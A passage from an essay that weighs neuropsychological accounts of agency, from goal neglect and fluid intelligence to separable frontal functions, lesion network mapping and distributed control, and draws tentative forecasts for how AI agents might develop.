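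Neglect was closely related to fluid intelligence. Among the healthy adults, it was almost certain in people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair, and it never occurred in those who scored more than one above. But few people were at either extreme, and the overall correlation was only 0.38. In a group of 41 people in their sixties, neglect had a correlation of 0.54 with fluid intelligence and 0.05 with vocabulary. Older people tend to keep their vocabulary as their ability to solve new problems declines, which is a much milder form of the pattern in Duncan's frontal patients.

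People who neglected the sign rarely corrected themselves. Of the 16 who failed the first two sets of four trials, only one passed the third. The experimenter then asked everyone to repeat the rule, and after each trial asked half of them which sign had appeared, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the 15 who were neglecting the sign started following the rule within eight trials and did the rest of the task correctly. With the older group, the experimenter eventually pointed out every mistake, and by the end everyone was using the sign correctly.

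They could evidently have switched sides all along, but had not made the rule part of how they did the task. Duncan and colleagues conclude that neglect is most likely when a task is new, has several requirements at once and gives little feedback about errors. A new job often meets all three conditions. Duncan also tried various prompts with the frontal patients, but the interim report omits the results, so it does not show whether reminders help them as much as they help healthy people.

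### Too many rules

Most limits on attention depend on how much a person has to do at a given moment, but goal neglect also depends on how much the experimenter explained beforehand. Bhandari and Duncan describe an experiment from 2008 in which people saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. One group had also learned to add up digits that had no shapes around them. The experimenter told this group that no such digits would appear, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, yet the people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules, typically by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

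Brain scans fit this result. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, participants learned either two rules or four, but only one rule applied at a time. When they had learned four, they missed more targets, and the multiple-demand network responded more weakly to the task-relevant images.

The strongest evidence that following rules draws on fluid intelligence comes from the 2012 study by Duncan and colleagues. They taught 88 adults two computer tasks with five rules each, and questioned them until they could state every rule. Participants still neglected 28 percent of the rules, meaning that they responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when the rule applied. In 65 percent of these cases they could recall the rule afterwards. Success at following the rules correlated more strongly with Culture Fair scores (0.57)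 than with any of four standard memory tests (0.35 to 0.45), although the difference from the best of these could have been chance. Leaving out forgotten rules did not change the 0.57 correlation. The tasks contained no puzzles, since the experimenter had explained exactly what to do. Participants had difficulty turning the explanation into behaviour, which Duncan thinks is the network's function.

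A correlation of 0.57 means that the two measures share only about a third of their variation, or nearly half after correction for measurement error. Fluid intelligence and the ability to follow new rules overlap substantially, but these results do not show that they are the same thing. The experiments also test goal maintenance only over minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether someone will start a task unprompted or persist with it for a week.

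Later work qualified the finding about the number of rules. Bhandari and Duncan gave people tasks with two unrelated halves. Adding rules to one half increased neglect in that half but not in the other, so neglect depended on how many rules people had to keep apart within one part of the task. Carroll and Bright (2016) found that difficulty in the moment also mattered, as performance depended more on fluid intelligence when two possible responses conflicted.

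Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017), in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, challenged the theory more directly. They gave 243 people versions of the letter task with three, four or five instructions, and the number of instructions made no difference to neglect. They suggest that the 2008 experiment produced more neglect because its two sets of rules overlapped, which fits Bhandari and Duncan's result. But fluid intelligence predicted neglect only weakly in younger adults, and in older adults it added nothing once reaction speed was taken into account. They think slow people may not activate the new rule before the next letters appear.

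Speed probably matters when the letters change every 0.4 seconds, but it explains Bhandari and Duncan's results less convincingly, because their participants had up to 20 seconds for each response and the correlation with Culture Fair scores was again 0.57. A more general version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, argues that adults differ in intelligence because their brains process information at different speeds, whereas children become more capable as they get older because their executive functions develop. If so, weak control and low fluid intelligence might go together in adults because both result from slow processing.

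### The forecast for AI

Duncan developed this theory to explain human behaviour, and these papers do not apply it to language models, so any AI forecast based on it is an inference. If organising one's own behaviour takes the same ability as solving new problems, a model that improves at new problems should improve as an agent too. It would have no agency overhang, because it would already be using whatever problem-solving ability it had to stay on task. Agents might still improve quickly, but only as quickly as general capability improves.

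This suggests another explanation for the gap that worried Ladish. GPT-4 did well on many exams, which reward learned knowledge, and poorly on long, unfamiliar tasks. If exams overstate a model's ability as the WAIS overstated that of Duncan's patients, GPT-4 had less unused ability than its scores suggested. Adding an executive layer would then not have helped much, because the model also had too little of the fluid intelligence that such a layer would need.

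If this view is right, an injury could destroy agency and leave knowledge intact, but it would also reduce fluid intelligence. Agency could not be added to a model on its own, because anything that made the model a much better agent should also help it solve short, unfamiliar problems. A scaffold that let a model finish much longer tasks without improving its answers to such problems would be evidence against the view.

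One result from the goal neglect experiments seems to count against this forecast. A few questions from the experimenter brought out an ability that people already had, which looks like a small overhang. But the experimenter knew which rule they were neglecting. The designer of a scaffold can likewise remind a model of requirements the designer has foreseen, as Hirzel and Jabbarvand did when they repeated the plan to coding agents. In an unfamiliar job, someone has to notice the requirement first, and on Duncan's account, noticing it is one of the things that require fluid intelligence.

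A bigger weakness is that much of the evidence consists of correlations between people. Human brains share a common design, and people learn in broadly similar ways. Developers can train a model heavily on one kind of task and hardly at all on another, so its abilities might not rise together as people's do. Only correlations among models' own scores can settle whether they do. Evidence from patients could still undermine the theory as an account of people. The most damaging case would be a patient whose fluid intelligence was as high as before the injury but who still could not organise a day.

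## The view that agency is several separate functions

Some people with frontal damage are slow to press a key when a light comes on. The task involves no problem-solving, so a loss of fluid intelligence doesn't easily explain the slowness. The neuropsychologists Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander gave simple tasks like this to patients who each had damage to one part of the frontal lobes. The type of error depended on which part was damaged, whereas if the frontal lobes contained a single executive, damage anywhere in them should cause similar errors. They concluded that there is no single executive, only several processes that different tasks combine in different ways.

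### Energising, setting up and monitoring

Energising, or starting and sustaining a response, is most impaired after damage to the upper part of the medial region, including the anterior cingulate cortex. These patients are typically slow. They press the right key, but late, and they produce few words when asked to name as many as they can that begin with a certain letter.

Setting up a task means learning which response goes with which signal. Patients with damage to the left lateral region tend to respond to the wrong things, such as an item that resembles the target. They make many of these errors before the task becomes routine.

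Monitoring depends more on the right lateral region. Stuss and Alexander tested it by varying the delay between a warning and the light. Suppose the light can come 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds after the warning, with equal probability. The chance that it comes at three seconds is one in five, but if it has not come by six seconds, it is certain to come at seven. Healthy people pick up on this and respond faster after long delays. Patients with right lateral damage do not speed up as healthy people do.

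This is stronger evidence than the frontal lobe paradox alone, because each group does worst on a different measure, much as in a double dissociation. But the groups were small, often about ten patients or fewer. The tasks also lasted only minutes, so it is an inference that the same processes keep a person on course through a working week.

The results are also compatible with a version of Norman and Shallice's theory in which the supervisor has separate parts. Shallice worked with Stuss and Alexander on dividing it this way. This division rules out a supervisor that works or fails as a unit.

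### How executive functions vary among healthy people

The psychologist Akira Miyake and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion without studying brain damage. In 2000 they gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three proposed functions. The functions were shifting (switching between tasks), updating (replacing old information in working memory with new) and inhibition (suppressing an automatic response, as in the Stroop task). For each function, they estimated what its three tasks had in common, which removed much of the noise in the individual scores.

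The correlations were 0.42 between shifting and inhibition, 0.56 between shifting and updating, and 0.63 between updating and inhibition, so any two functions shared 18 to 40 percent of their variation. If the three functions were one ability, the correlations would have been close to 1. Standard clinical tests also drew on different functions. Success at the card-sorting test, where the rule changes without warning, depended mainly on shifting, while success at a puzzle similar to the Tower of London depended more on inhibition.

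Miyake and his colleague Naomi Friedman later revised the model so that one common factor affects every task, a second factor affects only the updating tasks, and a third affects only the shifting tasks. Inhibition no longer has a separate factor, because the common factor accounts for everything the inhibition tasks share. Friedman and Miyake interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to direct other processing, which is close to goal maintenance.

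MacPherson and colleagues describe a study of 251 adults in their twenties that found the same three factors. The updating factor was related only to features of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and the shifting factor to features of white matter, which contains the long connections. This suggests that the factors reflect something about the brain as well as the choice of tests.

The common factor partly supports the opposing view, since Duncan could say it is the general ability he has in mind. However, Friedman and her colleagues found that updating was closely related to intelligence, while shifting and inhibition were hardly related to it once they accounted for the overlap among the three. People can apparently be good at some kinds of control without being especially good at solving new problems.

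The number of factors also changes with age. According to MacPherson and colleagues, researchers usually find one factor in preschool children, two in primary school children and three in adolescents, and the functions become harder to tell apart again in old age. Results can also differ within an age group. Earlier work on primary school children separated working memory from a combination of inhibition and shifting. Messer and colleagues tested 128 children of that age and also found two factors, but one was inhibition and the other covered everything else, including planning. The list of functions evidently depends partly on which tests researchers choose.

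A more basic limit of such correlations is that abilities that rise and fall together across people may still be separable within each person. Across cars, good brakes tend to go with a good engine, because expensive cars have both, yet a mechanic can remove either one. Miyake's method also cannot detect a function that none of the tests requires. In all nine tasks the experimenter told the students when to begin, so the study did not test whether they would have begun on their own.

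### Losing the drive to act

People with akinetic mutism hardly move or speak, although they are awake and not paralysed. The neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and his colleagues named the condition in 1941 after treating a girl with a cyst deep in her brain. She lay still and silent while her eyes followed people around the room. She recovered when the surgeons drained the cyst, so her abilities had evidently survived while she was not using them.

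The neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen later described a woman who developed the condition after a stroke in the medial part of her left frontal lobe. After recovering, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply. She said her mind had been empty and nothing had mattered. She did not describe trying and failing to speak, as someone with paralysis or a language disorder might.

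Neurologists call milder cases abulia. These patients may answer after a long pause, in a word or two, and then fall silent. A few who will not speak to a visitor talk quite normally when someone hands them a ringing telephone. Answering a telephone is a strong habit, and the ringing may prompt them to speak when they cannot start on their own.

Damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, for example from carbon monoxide poisoning, can cause a related condition called auto-activation deficit, which the neurologist Dominique Laplane described in the 1980s. Left alone, patients may sit or lie for hours doing nothing, without being bored. Many say their minds are blank. They can often answer a question or do a job well when someone asks them to, but afterwards they go back to doing nothing. One patient stood with his hands on a lawnmower for 45 minutes without starting to mow, but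 moved at once when his son told him to.

In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested whether these patients still cared about rewards by having 13 of them squeeze a handgrip. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze. In the other, a harder squeeze won a larger share of a sum of money that varied from trial to trial. The researchers also measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional response. They compared the results with those of 13 people with Parkinson's disease, which also affects the basal ganglia.

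Both groups adjusted their grip to instructions about equally well, and their sweating increased by similar amounts when more money was at stake. But the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, and the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Their bodies responded to the value of the money and their muscles could produce the force, so they seem to have lost a step between valuing a result and working for it. The woman who felt that nothing mattered may have lost the valuing itself, in which case "drive" also has more than one part.

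Duncan's theory does not easily explain this condition. Some of Laplane's patients had normal IQs, although Duncan thinks the kind of scale Laplane used can miss a loss of fluid intelligence. Even if the patients had such a loss, it would not explain their idleness. People who have always had low fluid intelligence do not sit still until someone speaks to them, and telling a patient to move does not help the patient solve a problem.

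Patients with utilisation behaviour show the reverse pattern. They readily start acting, picking up and using whatever is in front of them, but without a goal of their own. Together, the two conditions suggest that the drive to act and the control of action can fail separately. This comparison comes from case reports, though, and nobody has given both kinds of patient the same tests.

### The dispute over mapping the will

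In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), Darby, Joutsa and colleagues tried to find where the brain produces the will to act. They also studied the sense of causing one's own actions, which they call "agency", though this report uses the word differently. People with alien limb syndrome lack this sense for one of their limbs. For example, a person's arm may reach out and grasp something while the person insists that someone or something else moved it.

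Darby and colleagues collected published scans of 28 patients with akinetic mutism or abulia and 50 with alien limb syndrome. The damage was in many different places. Of the 28 patients who had lost the will to act, only 21 percent had damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, and 29 percent had damage to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia.

They then used a method called lesion network mapping to find what the scattered lesions had in common. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the areas whose activity tends to rise and fall with activity at that spot. They then overlaid the results from all the patients. All 28 lesions that had impaired the will to act were in places connected to the anterior cingulate cortex. Of the 50 alien limb lesions, 45 were in places connected to the precuneus, a region on the inner face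 of the parietal lobe.

To check that these networks were specific, Darby and colleagues compared the lesions with others that cause similar physical symptoms. People with weakness on one side of the body cannot move the affected limbs but still want to. People with hemichorea make involuntary movements on one side but accept the movements as their own. The networks still differed after this comparison. Taken at face value, the study shows that wanting to act and feeling responsible for an action depend on different networks.

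Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method produces much the same map whatever the condition. The healthy scans can be represented as a table, *C*, in which each row lists how strongly one brain region is connected to all the others. For each patient, the method adds up the rows for the regions the lesion covers. If another table, *M*, records which regions each patient's lesion covers, the final map is the sum over patients of *M* × *C*. With enough scattered lesions, this approaches the sum of all the rows in *C*, which shows how well connected each region is in general and does not depend on the patients' symptoms.

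They tested this on Darby's alien limb lesions. When they moved the lesions to random positions 1,000 times, the maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original. When they chose completely random locations instead, the median was 0.84. They also found that the published map for the loss of will looked like those for migraine, schizophrenia and vertigo. The anterior cingulate cortex was among the most common regions in the 102 published maps they analysed, so its appearance in Darby's results is less informative than it seemed.

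Darby and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that their spot in the precuneus has relatively few connections overall, and that the comparison groups should cancel out any general bias. They also found two different networks, which counts against such a bias. But van den Heuvel and colleagues note that when lesions cluster, the map mostly reflects the network they are in. More than a third of the alien limb lesions were in the parietal lobes, while the lesions that impaired the will were mostly in the cingulate cortex and structures deep in the brain, and this difference alone could explain why the two maps differ.

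Michael Fox, who helped to develop the method and worked on Darby's study, has defended it. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Fox and Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their own data and found that the maps did differ by condition. They say the critics left out the comparisons with other conditions that make the method specific. Van den Heuvel replied that further tests cannot fix a method that draws every map from the same table. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published clear instructions for the analysis. Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, told The Transmitter that researchers should also check whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*).

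Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' size and shape, and counted only connections stronger than this random placement would produce. Some connections passed this test for visual problems, memory loss and stuttering, but none did for migraine or for a mixture of lesions from different conditions. The result for the mixture is reassuring, because such a mixture should not have its own network. In a similar check by van den Heuvel and colleagues, 70 of 78 maps did not differ from those of random lesions. Cui and colleagues included alien limb lesions in their mixture but did not present a separate map for them, so their paper does not show whether Darby's result would pass their test.

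Even a valid map would not show how the damage causes the symptom. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the method relies on correlations and cannot identify which connections cause a symptom. He proposes testing the candidate circuits in animals by altering them directly. Darby and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their study cannot show whether akinetic mutism comes from a failure to want a movement, to select it or to start it.

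Other research also finds a less clear division between will and authorship. *Alien limb syndrome* cites studies that link the condition to the medial frontal lobe and the front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Damage to the medial frontal lobe can also cause akinetic mutism. For now, Darby's maps add little to the case for separate functions. The patients' behaviour is better evidence. Some barely act at all, while others act and disown the action, and this difference does not depend on how anyone analyses a scan.

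### Building the parts separately

In a related argument about AI, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author divide agency into goals, the capacity to act, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to plan. One person usually has all four, but they can be separated. A patient in a coma may contribute only wishes, while a doctor does the rest. A driver who follows a navigation app chooses the destination and steers, while the app plans the route. AI developers could put each component in a different system and use a scaffold to pass information between them.

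The main attraction is safety. A planner could help people get what they want without pursuing goals of its own, and inspectors might find separate components easier to check. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author warn that training a strong general planner might accidentally give it goals, and that moving information between components adds overhead. They describe possible designs but do not predict that these will be easy to build or work better than a single model.

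Engineers need not divide agency the way the brain does, and Cotton-Barratt's list differs from the neuropsychologists'. It omits getting started and monitoring, so a system could have all four of his components and still do nothing, or continue with a plan that had already failed.

Getting started is a striking case, because its loss is so devastating in people and so easy to make up for in software. A basic chatbot does nothing until a message arrives, much like a patient with auto-activation deficit. The loop in a scaffold solves this with a few lines of code. AutoGPT had such a loop, and its habit of going in circles is what one would expect if drive and monitoring are different functions and it had only the first. (Duncan could reply that it lacked the general ability to see that it was stuck.)

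### The forecast for AI

If agency consists of several functions, an injury can remove just one of them, and developers may be able to add them one at a time. Some will probably arrive years before others, and coding agents already seem good at maintaining goals. Better planning would not help an agent much if the agent still could not tell when a plan had failed.

A long task usually needs all the functions, so the weakest one limits performance. Improving a function that is already strong helps little, while improving the weakest helps more until another becomes the weakest. Progress would therefore be uneven, with many small gains and a few large ones. The largest gain might come when the last function reaches an adequate level, since the others would already be adequate. An observer could then think that someone had finally added agency, even though the last function was no more important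 than the others.

A jump of this kind would be hard to distinguish from the one Ladish feared, except by what happens beforehand. On the several-functions view, each repair should change how agents fail. For example, agents that used to forget their goal should start to fail because they miss their own mistakes. If training on one function instead improved all the others by about as much, that would favor Duncan's view. Human data are compatible with either result, since Miyake's three functions overlap substantially but are not the same.

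The forecast's main weakness is that researchers don't agree on which functions make up agency. Stuss and Alexander, Miyake, and Cotton-Barratt each divide it differently, and Miyake changed his own division when he revised his model. Without a list fixed in advance, someone who believes the forecast can explain any disappointing AI agent by naming another missing function, and can't know which function will be the last.

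## The view that agency is spread across the whole system

Researchers may disagree about which functions make up agency because the brain does not divide its work into those functions. On the fourth view, control comes from interactions among many parts of the brain, and no part is in charge of the others. Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2016) argue for this view in *Control without controllers*. The same cells could both control a process and carry it out, but most research on executive control, they write, assumes that the brain has specialised control modules in particular places. That assumption seems natural because controlling a process is different from carrying it out.

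### Control without a controller

Eisenreich and colleagues take their examples from animals that live in groups. An ant colony sends out more foragers when food is plentiful, although no ant knows how much food there is. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (Suen and Navlakha, 2022) describes the kind of rule that makes this possible. An ant that returns with food briefly touches antennae with ants in the nest, which prompts more of them to leave. Suppose each successful return raises the departure rate by one ant a minute, and each minute without a return halves it (the numbers are made up). If 40 ants a minute are leaving when the food runs out, only five will be leaving three minutes later, and an observer might think one ant had told the others to stop searching.

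Honeybees looking for a new home show how such a system can choose between options. Scouts dance to advertise the sites they have found, and they dance longer for better sites, so those sites attract more scouts. They also butt bees dancing for rival sites, which makes those bees stop. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm moves there. In a brain that worked like this, many regions would each respond to the merits of the options, and the options would compete until one prevailed.

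Competition alone could also produce the result that Norman and Shallice attribute to a supervisor. In the coffee example, "add sugar" led "carry the cup to the table" by 8 to 6 until the supervisor intervened. The sight of the guest, the memory of what the guest asked for and the expectation of an awkward moment might each add 1 to "carry the cup", from three different regions, and bring it to 9. Losing one of these influences would produce a tie, and losing two would let "add sugar" win. Damage to different regions could therefore cause the same lapse, which fits the fact that "frontal" symptoms can follow damage outside the frontal lobes.

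### Decision signals across the brain

If many regions contribute to a decision, signs of it should appear in many regions. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, tested this in mice. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings of 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, made in 12 laboratories while 139 mice did the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch was more likely to appear on one side for a while, and then on the other. On some trials it was invisible, so the mouse could do better than chance only by using its recent experience.

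In the tenth of a second before the mouse turned the wheel, the activity of 4 percent of neurons was related to the direction of the turn. These neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, while those in many cortical areas were relatively weak. According to *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, activity in at least 20 to 30 percent of regions, from the first visual relay to the motor cortex, also reflected where the mouse expected the patch to appear.

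Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. Recordings cannot establish this, because they show where information about a decision is present but not whether the decision depends on that information being there. A region may receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere, perhaps to prepare for the movement. Meshulam and colleagues themselves say they cannot tell whether the different systems make specific contributions.

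To find out which regions are necessary, researchers have to switch them off. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) did this in a similar task in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*. They used mice genetically modified so that laser light could silence a small patch of cortex, and they tested 52 sites. Activity rose across the whole upper surface of the cortex before a movement, but silencing biased the mice's choices only when it affected the visual cortex or the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Silencing the primary motor cortex had only minor effects, although it had some of the strongest activity before movements. Most of the widespread activity was apparently unnecessary for this task.

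However, silencing one area at a time can miss its role if another area serves as a backup. Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, trained mice to push or pull a joystick depending on a vibration they had felt before a delay. Silencing either of two motor areas during the delay did not affect their choice, but silencing both did. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* describes an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a frontal motor area while mice were remembering a cue. The mice made more mistakes when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds, but not when it was longer, because the signals representing the cue had time to recover. Silencing a visual area caused mistakes after both short and long delays, so the two areas were not interchangeable.

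How much an area matters also depends on the task. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* reports that silencing either of two areas towards the back of the cortex impaired mice more in complex navigation tasks than in a simple one. The mouse experiments are good evidence that several areas together hold information for a few seconds. They do not show that control is spread evenly, and turning a wheel is a much simpler task than running a household.

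Hayden's own group has since moved towards a less evenly distributed picture, based on recordings from people. In *Neural basis of compositional control*, Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The participants used a joystick to chase fleeing squares, often two at once with different point values. Their movements fitted the mixture *u* = *w* × *u*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the movements that would best catch each square and *w* is the weight on the more valuable one. Between 36 and 43 percent of the time, *w* was between 0.15 and 0.85, so both squares were influencing their movements.

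Neural activity in the anterior cingulate cortex predicted large changes in *w*, while activity in the hippocampus tracked the current mixture and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected what the squares were worth. Chericoni and colleagues suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex is a "meta-controller", which is similar to what Hayden had earlier suggested was unnecessary. These findings are easier to reconcile with several specialised functions than with control that is not located in any particular region. But they are also recordings, from only three regions, so they cannot show that the anterior cingulate cortex is necessary or that no other region does the same job.

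### Why a dissociation need not reveal a separate part

Some patients with frontal lobe damage seem to have lost agency and little else, and anyone who thinks agency is spread across the brain has to explain them. The usual answer is that agency may be harder than the abilities these patients keep, so damage that isn't specific to agency could still affect it most. The same explanation is possible for any single dissociation, in which patients lose one ability but keep another.

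Suppose every mental task draws on one shared resource, such as coordination between brain regions, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. Describing how to organise a dinner takes 50 units, and organising one takes 80. If an injury leaves a patient with 70 units, the patient can still describe the dinner as well as before but can no longer organise it. An examiner would find that knowledge had survived and agency had not, even though both tasks depend entirely on the same damaged resource.

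Davies recounts the work of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who destroyed different amounts of cortex in rats. Rats that had learned a complex maze did much worse if they lost more than 15 percent of their cortex, wherever the damage was. Rats that had learned a simple maze were unaffected by losses of up to 50 percent. Yet Lashley also found that the ability to tell light from dark depended on a single visual area, so a brain can have both distributed and localised functions. Some researchers think a shared resource also explains the mistakes that brain-damaged people make in everyday tasks.

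A double dissociation is harder to explain this way. Organising a dinner requires 80 units and describing it requires 50, so anyone with enough to organise it also has enough to describe it. A single patient who could organise the dinner but not describe it would refute the explanation.

To establish a double dissociation, though, patients have to be compared with each other on each task. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria warns that damage to a single resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose patient A has 70 units of the resource left and scores 90 on describing and 70 on organising, while patient B has 40 units left and scores 20 on describing and 40 on organising. Patient A does worse at organising than describing, and patient B shows the reverse, but patient A beats patient B on both tasks. Describing might hold up well after moderate damage and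 then collapse, while organising declines steadily. Shallice's test excludes cases like this because it requires each patient to beat the other on one task.

### Damaging a single network

Even a double dissociation that passes this test can occur without a separate part for each task. Plaut (1995) showed this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* by damaging an artificial neural network that he had trained to read. The network converted a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a set of features. Feed-forward connections turned the letters into a rough version of the meaning. Recurrent connections then passed this version back through the network, so that features that usually go together could restore any that were missing. Concrete words, such as "bed", gained more from this step because they had more features than abstract words, such as "truth".

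When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the rough version got worse. The recurrent connections could often repair it for concrete words, so abstract words suffered more. Damaging the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, because they relied on those repairs. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that, under standard reasoning, this pattern would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. But both kinds of words used both sets of connections, so the network had no such modules.

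Chance also played a part. Plaut removed connections at random, and damage to one set sometimes caused the problem that usually followed damage to the other. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that if researchers damage one network many times, the results will form a bell curve, and the cases at its two ends will look like a double dissociation. This is a serious problem for single-case studies, because doctors tend to write up unusual patients. It is less of a problem for Stuss and Alexander, who compared groups of patients by where their damage was. Plaut's main result still applies to their work, because damage in different places could impair energising and monitoring to different degrees even if both depended on the same network.

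Practice can create dissociations too. Bullinaria gives the example of a network learning to pronounce English words. Training it on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", while training it on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Because regular words reinforce each other, the network learns them sooner and loses them only after more damage. But an irregular word that appears very often in training can become as resistant to damage as a regular one. Bullinaria found that damage throughout a network could produce a true double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Something similar might help explain why a patient can chat normally but not plan an unfamiliar errand, since people get far more practice at chatting.

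Shallice defended double dissociations even though he knew they could mislead. In a 1988 book he listed several systems without modules that could produce them, including overlapping regions and maps like that of the visual field. But he knew of no case in which two lesions in a properly distributed network had produced a strong double dissociation. The apparent exceptions were networks so small that single artificial neurons acted as modules. Later simulations have weakened this defence but not refuted it. The double dissociation in Plaut's network correctly indicated that two sets of connections did different jobs, but it was a poor guide to what those jobs were. On this reading, Stuss and Alexander's results show that the frontal lobes are not uniform, but "energising" and "monitoring" may not be the right names for the parts.

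In 1994 the psychologist Martha Farah criticised a more basic assumption, which she called the locality assumption, that when one part of the brain is damaged, the others go on working as before. One of her examples was a network built with James McClelland, which stored what things look like separately from what they do. Most of its knowledge about animals was visual. When they damaged only the visual part, the network also lost knowledge of what animals do, because the undamaged part had relied on the damaged one. A doctor who saw this in a patient might conclude that the brain has a separate store of knowledge about animals. Plaut drew a different lesson in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994).

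If Farah is right, a patient's failure to act may come partly from healthy regions that no longer receive the signals they need. That makes it risky to infer what a damaged region did from what the patient can no longer do.

The hardest cases for the distributed view are small lesions that do severe harm, such as the basal ganglia lesions that cause auto-activation deficit. If control were spread evenly, the size of a lesion should matter more than its location, as it did in Lashley's experiments with a complex maze. Supporters can reply that a distributed system may still have hubs. Closing a major airport disrupts flights across a continent, although the airport does not run the airlines. This reply is reasonable, but if losing a hub stops people from starting things and leaves much of the rest of the mind intact, the hub is, for practical purposes, a removable part.

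### Prediction first, control afterwards

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* applies a version of this view to language models. Control is much older than thought, since even bacteria, which have no nervous system, steer towards food. In animals, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body breathing and upright, loops through the basal ganglia help to select actions, and the cortex adds predictions that influence both. Newer circuits mostly adjusted older ones rather than replacing them. A person with frontal damage has therefore lost one influence on a system that still controls itself at many other levels, whereas a language model without a scaffold lacks those other levels.

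Language models learn from text, which mostly records what people did after they had worked out how. This teaches a model a lot about how to do things, but little about how its own actions go wrong. Once it starts to act, a small mistake can put it in a situation unlike those in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. The connection to the scaffold is also fragile, because changing the wording of a prompt or the format of stored memories can alter what an agent does even if the task stays the same.

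The paper describes a range of designs, from systems that only advise people to "integrated agents" that learn to perceive, remember and act as a whole. It does not conclude that AI has to resemble a brain. Integrated agents should cope better with surprises, but they need experience that is expensive to collect, and they will be harder to inspect. Ordinary agents are already becoming more integrated. As developers train models on long sequences of actions, the models learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover, all of which the scaffold used to handle.

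Perrier and Bennett (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, they argue that language model agents are too unstable to count as agents in the usual sense. A language model keeps no record of its own between calls. Its output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Small changes in wording can have large effects, and the model gets information about its surroundings only through text, which may be ambiguous or incomplete. Perrier and Bennett doubt that such a system stays the same from one moment to the next, which it would have to do to pursue a goal of its own. They want developers to measure its stability before, during and after deployment.

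Most of these are problems with the model on its own. If agency belongs to the whole system, the scaffold's record of events is part of the agent, so the model's lack of memory doesn't seem to show that the agent has none. Perrier and Bennett answer that a model may interpret the same record differently each time, and that important details lose their influence as the record grows. This does happen, but researchers need to measure how often. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested rarely lost track of their goal, so instability looks more like a fault that developers can reduce than a barrier to agency.

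Park (2026), in *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, argues that executive control depends on explicit memory, which stores facts and events, often after a single exposure. People need the hippocampus to form these memories, which they use to imagine the future and make plans. Park compares training a language model to slowly forming a habit, because both involve small adjustments after many errors. A model can plan well within its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, but Park thinks a year-long project would also require explicit memory.

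Some of Park's evidence is correlational, such as a study in which people with Down syndrome who had poor explicit memory also had weaker executive function. Patient HM, who could not form new explicit memories, is more informative. His IQ remained above average, but he depended on others' care for the rest of his life. Memory therefore seems necessary for agency over days, even if not over minutes. But Park proposes adding a memory module, which sounds like the single missing part that the distributed view rejects. Park accepts that the module would work only if the model's reasoning could use it properly, and that this is an open question. If it could not, developers would have to change the rest of the model too.

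### The forecast for AI

If agency belongs to the whole system, an injury can only weaken the system until demanding tasks fail. It cannot remove agency and leave everything else intact. Developers also cannot add agency to a finished model as a single part, because a planner, a memory or a self-checking routine would help only as far as the model had learned to work with it. Agency would improve through broad training, in which the whole system acts and learns from the results, or through a redesign that combines prediction, memory and action from the start.

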